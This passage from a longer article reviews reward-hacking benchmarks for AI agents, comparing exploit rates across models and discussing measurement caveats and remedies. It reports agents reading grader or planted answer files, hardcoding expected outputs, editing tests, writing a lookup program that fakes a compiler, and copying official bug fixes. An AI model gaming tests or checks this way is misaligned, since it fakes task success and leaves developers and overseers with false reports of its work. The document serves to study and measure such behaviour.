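*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on data processing, log analysis, program optimization and file reconstruction. Each model worked in a sandbox with a command line and 15 minutes per task. The benchmark then applied fixed rules to the record of each run to detect exploits, such as reading the grader's files or inventing the output of a skipped step. In one run, o3 had to extract identifiers from a 50-megabyte log. It found a file of precomputed answers that the task hadn't mentioned and copied from it, which took two tool calls instead of about eight. The answer was right, so the run counted as both a success and an exploit.

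The hard versions of the tasks kept the same loopholes but required more honest work, through larger files, tighter limits and extra hidden checks.

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
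| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The most informative comparison is between the two DeepSeek models, which share an architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek trained V3 mainly with supervised fine-tuning and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning applied directly to the pretrained model. V3 exploited the tasks in 0.6% of runs (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%).

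V3 and R1-Zero share the same pretraining, so a difference in the base model can't explain the gap. But R1-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning that V3 mostly lacks, and without V3's supervised fine-tuning. Thaman therefore calls the comparison observational, not a single-variable ablation. Some of the gap could come from fine-tuning that made V3 better behaved. In the Countdown experiments described earlier, fine-tuning on mostly honest solutions lowered the rate at which one small model later cheated.

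A clean test would need four versions of the model: one with neither kind of post-training, two with one kind each, and one with both. That would still only compare models with and without reinforcement learning. Showing that hacking keeps rising with more reinforcement learning would require checkpoints from a single run.

Each model attempted ten instances of each of the four task families. With six scored steps per instance and 35 longer chains of tasks, that gives about 275 scored runs per model, which fits the published intervals. V3's rate therefore comes from one or two exploits, and R1-Zero's from about 38. Thaman also reports V3's rate in each family as between 0.4% and 0.8%. But a family has only 60 scored steps, so a single exploit would give a rate of 1.7%. These family rates can't be simple proportions, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

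Undetected exploits affect the low rates most. Thaman read 50 runs that the rules had not flagged and found no missed exploits, but a sample that small can't exclude a miss rate of about 6%, ten times V3's measured rate. Thaman therefore treats the rates as lower bounds.

### Pairs from the same company

Thaman finds the same pattern at the other three companies, where the model that relies more on reinforcement learning for reasoning has the higher exploit rate. The rate rises from GPT-4o to o3 at OpenAI, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet at Anthropic, and from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Pro at Google. Thaman does not claim that these comparisons rule out differences in capability or training data as explanations.

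Four companies are also a small sample. If each pair were a coin toss, all four would point this way one time in sixteen. The comparison also depends on judging which model in each pair relies more on reinforcement learning, and the companies do not publish comparable figures for how much they used. In the Anthropic pair, the model classed as relying more on reinforcement learning, 3.7 Sonnet, is the older one. Anthropic's exploit rate fell from that release to the newer one while its models solved slightly more tasks, so a reader could as easily cite the pair as evidence that newer models hack less.

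The table also shows that a correlation across released models can establish little. The correlation between tasks solved and exploit rate is 0.26 over all 13 models, but 0.61 without the two Claude 4.5 models. Whether more capable models appear to hack more therefore depends heavily on two models from one company.

Comparing each model with itself on standard and hard tasks avoids these problems. All 13 models exploited the hard tasks more often, with each model's training, safety work and settings unchanged. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on standard tasks and 23 on hard ones, so difficulty probably drove the increase. This suggests that a stronger model could hack less on an old benchmark and just as much on tasks that are hard for it, although the comparison does not measure how capability affects hacking.

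### When the gap measures skill

*SpecBench* seems to contradict the claim that stronger models hack more. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. Coding agents can see tests that check one feature at a time, while hidden tests combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests check table joins and row grouping separately, and a hidden test uses both in one query. The gap is the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

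Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, had smaller gaps between their pass rates on visible and hidden tests. But every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap was close to the share of hidden tests that the model failed. The trend may therefore mean only that stronger models write better software.

A manual review of the generated programs supports this reading. Deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces failed when a test combined them. One database written this way passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. *SpecBench* counts that 65-point gap as reward hacking, but the gap is weak evidence about how often a model tries to cheat.

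### More steps with the same model

*SpecBench* also varies the number of steps an agent may take. At each step, an outer program prompts the agent to revise its code, runs the visible tests and selects which version to develop next. The model's weights stay fixed, so allowing more steps adds retries with feedback and gives the program more candidates to select from.

The typical gap never reached zero, and in several settings it widened late in the search. The worst gaps often grew too. The typical gap stayed fairly flat for one search method, which always kept the best-scoring version so far. These results show that longer search does not reliably remove the gap, but they do not show that longer search always widens it.

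The appendix of the same document reprints an earlier study with a more striking figure, a rise in reward hacking from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. Agents in that study sped up 43 pieces of graphics-processor code called kernels. The proxy was the speed of the kernel alone, and the real objective was the speed of training a whole model with it. The researchers counted a task as hacked if the proxy improved and the training speed did not.

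That criterion can include honest work. If a kernel takes 2% of training time, doubling its speed saves only 1% overall, which measurement noise could hide. The share can also rise because more tasks have some proxy gain after 100 steps than after 10.

The ranking of models in the earlier study depended on the benchmark and the measure. Of three models, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest hacking rate on the kernels (84.0%) and the lowest on a set of algorithm problems (33.3%). GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest rate on the kernels (70.5%) but the largest average gap between proxy and real improvement.

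The clearest case of search selecting an exploit is in *SpecBench*. In one run, Codex wrote a real C compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the run, it wrote a program that recognized the test inputs and looked up stored answers. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search returned it because its visible score was higher. With a smaller step budget, the search might have returned the real compiler.

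### A flat trend over time

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) looked for a trend in reward hacking across model release dates. They took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks, and put the tests in a folder that the agent could edit, so it could hardcode the expected answers or change the tests. Another model flagged suspicious solutions, and a person checked them.

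Gabor and colleagues found no significant trend in hacking over time across ten models tested with the same software. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, hacking fell as capability rose. They warn that the benchmark stayed the same while the models improved, so they can't rule out that hacking moved to harder tasks. Thaman's results on hard tasks make that more plausible.

Reasoning effort also changed over the series. Gabor and colleagues ran most of OpenAI's reasoning models at high effort but GPT-5.5 at medium. Earlier Claude reasoning models had a 32,000-token thinking budget, while Claude Opus 4.7 ran at medium effort. The newer models' hacking rates would look too low if longer reasoning helps a model find exploits, or too high if it helps a model solve problems honestly.

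### Tasks with no honest solution

A weak model gains more from cheating on a difficult task than a strong model does. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes this difference by changing the tests of existing programming problems to contradict the specification. An agent can then pass only by violating the specification, for example by editing the tests or hardcoding the wrong answer they require.

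In terms of the three-answer programming example, the probability of a correct answer that passes is zero for every model. Differences in models' ability to solve tasks honestly therefore don't affect the result, which makes comparisons of their willingness and ability to cheat easier to interpret. But the benchmark can't measure how often a model cheats when honest work would succeed, which is where extra capability could reduce hacking.

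Gabor and colleagues also point out that many of the recorded violations correct a wrong test, which a developer might welcome, although the instructions told the agents not to modify the tests. They add that the benchmark counts only agents that pass. In *EvilGenie*, Claude Sonnet 4 hardcoded some answers and still failed other visible tests, so counting only passing runs would have missed those attempts.

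### One model, many rates

A single model's reward hacking rate varies so much between benchmarks that a difference between two models on one benchmark is weak evidence of how they differ in general. Gabor and colleagues collect figures for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, some from their own tests and some from other evaluators.

| Evaluation | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| *EvilGenie*, 145 clear problems | 0.7% | 2.1% |
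| *EvilGenie*, 9 ambiguous problems | 44.4% | 33.3% |
| *ImpossibleBench*, contest problems | about 0% | about 5% |
| METR's task suites | 2.3% | no figure |
| Anthropic's coding tasks, hidden tests | no figure | 5% |
| Anthropic's coding tasks, automatic classifier | no figure | 14% |

The ambiguous problems have several valid answers, but the tests accept only one, so some are nearly impossible to pass honestly. Four of GPT-5's nine attempts were hacks, a rate with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 79%. The last two rows come from the same tasks in Anthropic's system card, a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks. The measured rate for those tasks differed almost threefold depending on the detection method.

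METR's results for o3 vary even more between benchmarks. The model hacked in 30.4% of runs on RE-Bench and 0.7% on HCAST. One possible reason is that it could see the scoring function on RE-Bench.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, the ranking of o3 and GLM-5.1 also depends on which loophole the evaluator planted. In puzzles, o3 read a planted solution file in 29.1% of its attempts and GLM-5.1 did so in 10%. In two-player games, o3 never read its opponent's leaked instructions, while GLM-5.1 read them in 60% of attempts.

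In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of evaluation and safety. They argue that researchers should not pool different kinds of reward hacking into one rate, and they treat METR's rates as specific to its tasks and the software around the model. They also avoid comparing numbers across papers whose methods measure different quantities. By the same reasoning, one can't estimate the effect of model size by comparing published rates for small and large models.

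### The rise and fall of 2026

The most recent comparison, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), covers models up to GPT-6 Astra. It examined 3,810 successful runs on five benchmarks and counted a violation only if the record showed a concrete way of bypassing the task, a deliberate choice to use it and an effect on the grade. The largest changes were on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents fix bugs in real software projects.

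| Model | Developer | Tasks with a violation | Tasks compared | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 12 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 36 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 4 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 2 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 71 | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 0 | 96 | 0% |

The rate of hacking fell sharply in the third model from both companies, although someone who had seen only the first two from each would have predicted an increase.

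Much of the rise and fall came from agents copying the official repair, which the project's version history sometimes contained. Across the five benchmarks, these violations fell from 84 with GPT-5.6 Sol to 1 with GPT-6 Astra. An agent can copy the repair only if it has access to the history or the internet. Luo and colleagues did not make that access equal across the models, so they do not attribute the fall to better alignment. A change in the test set-up may also have contributed.

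The rates also leave out failed runs. A model that stops copying the repair may fail the task, and that task drops out of the comparison. Luo and colleagues checked this effect for the Claude models. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed, Fable 5's rate was 67% instead of 73%, so leaving out failed runs explains only a small part of the fall.

Luo and colleagues counted a task as a violation if any successful attempt contained one, and some models had several attempts per task. As with best-of-n, more attempts can therefore raise a model's violation rate even if its chance of a violation on each attempt stays the same.

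### If developers raise all three together

Forecasting alone may not require separating the effects of capability, reinforcement learning and test-time search. Developers usually increase all three together, and as long as they keep doing so, a correlation across released models can predict the next model's reward hacking well without showing which variable caused it.

Recent releases suggest that capability, amount of optimization and search breadth don't move together, or that another factor offsets their effect. Claude 4.5 hacked less than 3.7 Sonnet on Thaman's tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro violations fell sharply between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A forecast based on the combined trend would have been wrong both times and would not have shown which factor had changed.

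The second reply is that each variable has its own remedy: stopping training earlier, sampling fewer answers or repairing the proxy. The table shows how the choice of remedy affects the outcome. The first model is the one from the previous section, trained to 1/λ = 5 and then used with best-of-16. The second is the same except that it writes the exploit ten times as often before training.

| Change | Exploits, first model | Exploits, second model |
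|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 74.5% |
| Sample one answer instead of 16 | 0.9% | 8.2% |
| Skip the training and keep best-of-16 | 1.6% | 14.9% |
| Cap the score at 1 and keep both | 0.3% | 3.2% |

Any of the changes would make the first model fairly safe. The second model would still have a substantial exploit rate if it were sampled only once or if the training were skipped, and the cap works best for it. A forecaster who knew only that hacking was rising could not tell which change to recommend.

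Thaman's results show that repairing the proxy can work for real models. Thaman hid unnecessary files, moved the grader out of the models' reach, randomized intermediate outputs and checked each step. Together, these changes cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The models were the same throughout, so neither their capability nor their training can explain the fall.

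Other attempts at repair were less successful. When *SpecBench* added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on a database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler. Luo and colleagues blocked one route to a protected answer and confirmed that the recorded exploit no longer worked, but in fresh runs, one attempt in seven found a second copy of the answer elsewhere in the environment. Thaman expects such repairs to bring diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits.

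A company that buys access to a finished model can't shorten the model's training, but it can sample fewer answers or fix its own tests. To choose between these, it can run the model with different sample counts and with the loopholes in its tests open and closed. Published reward hacking rates for other models aren't enough to make that choice.
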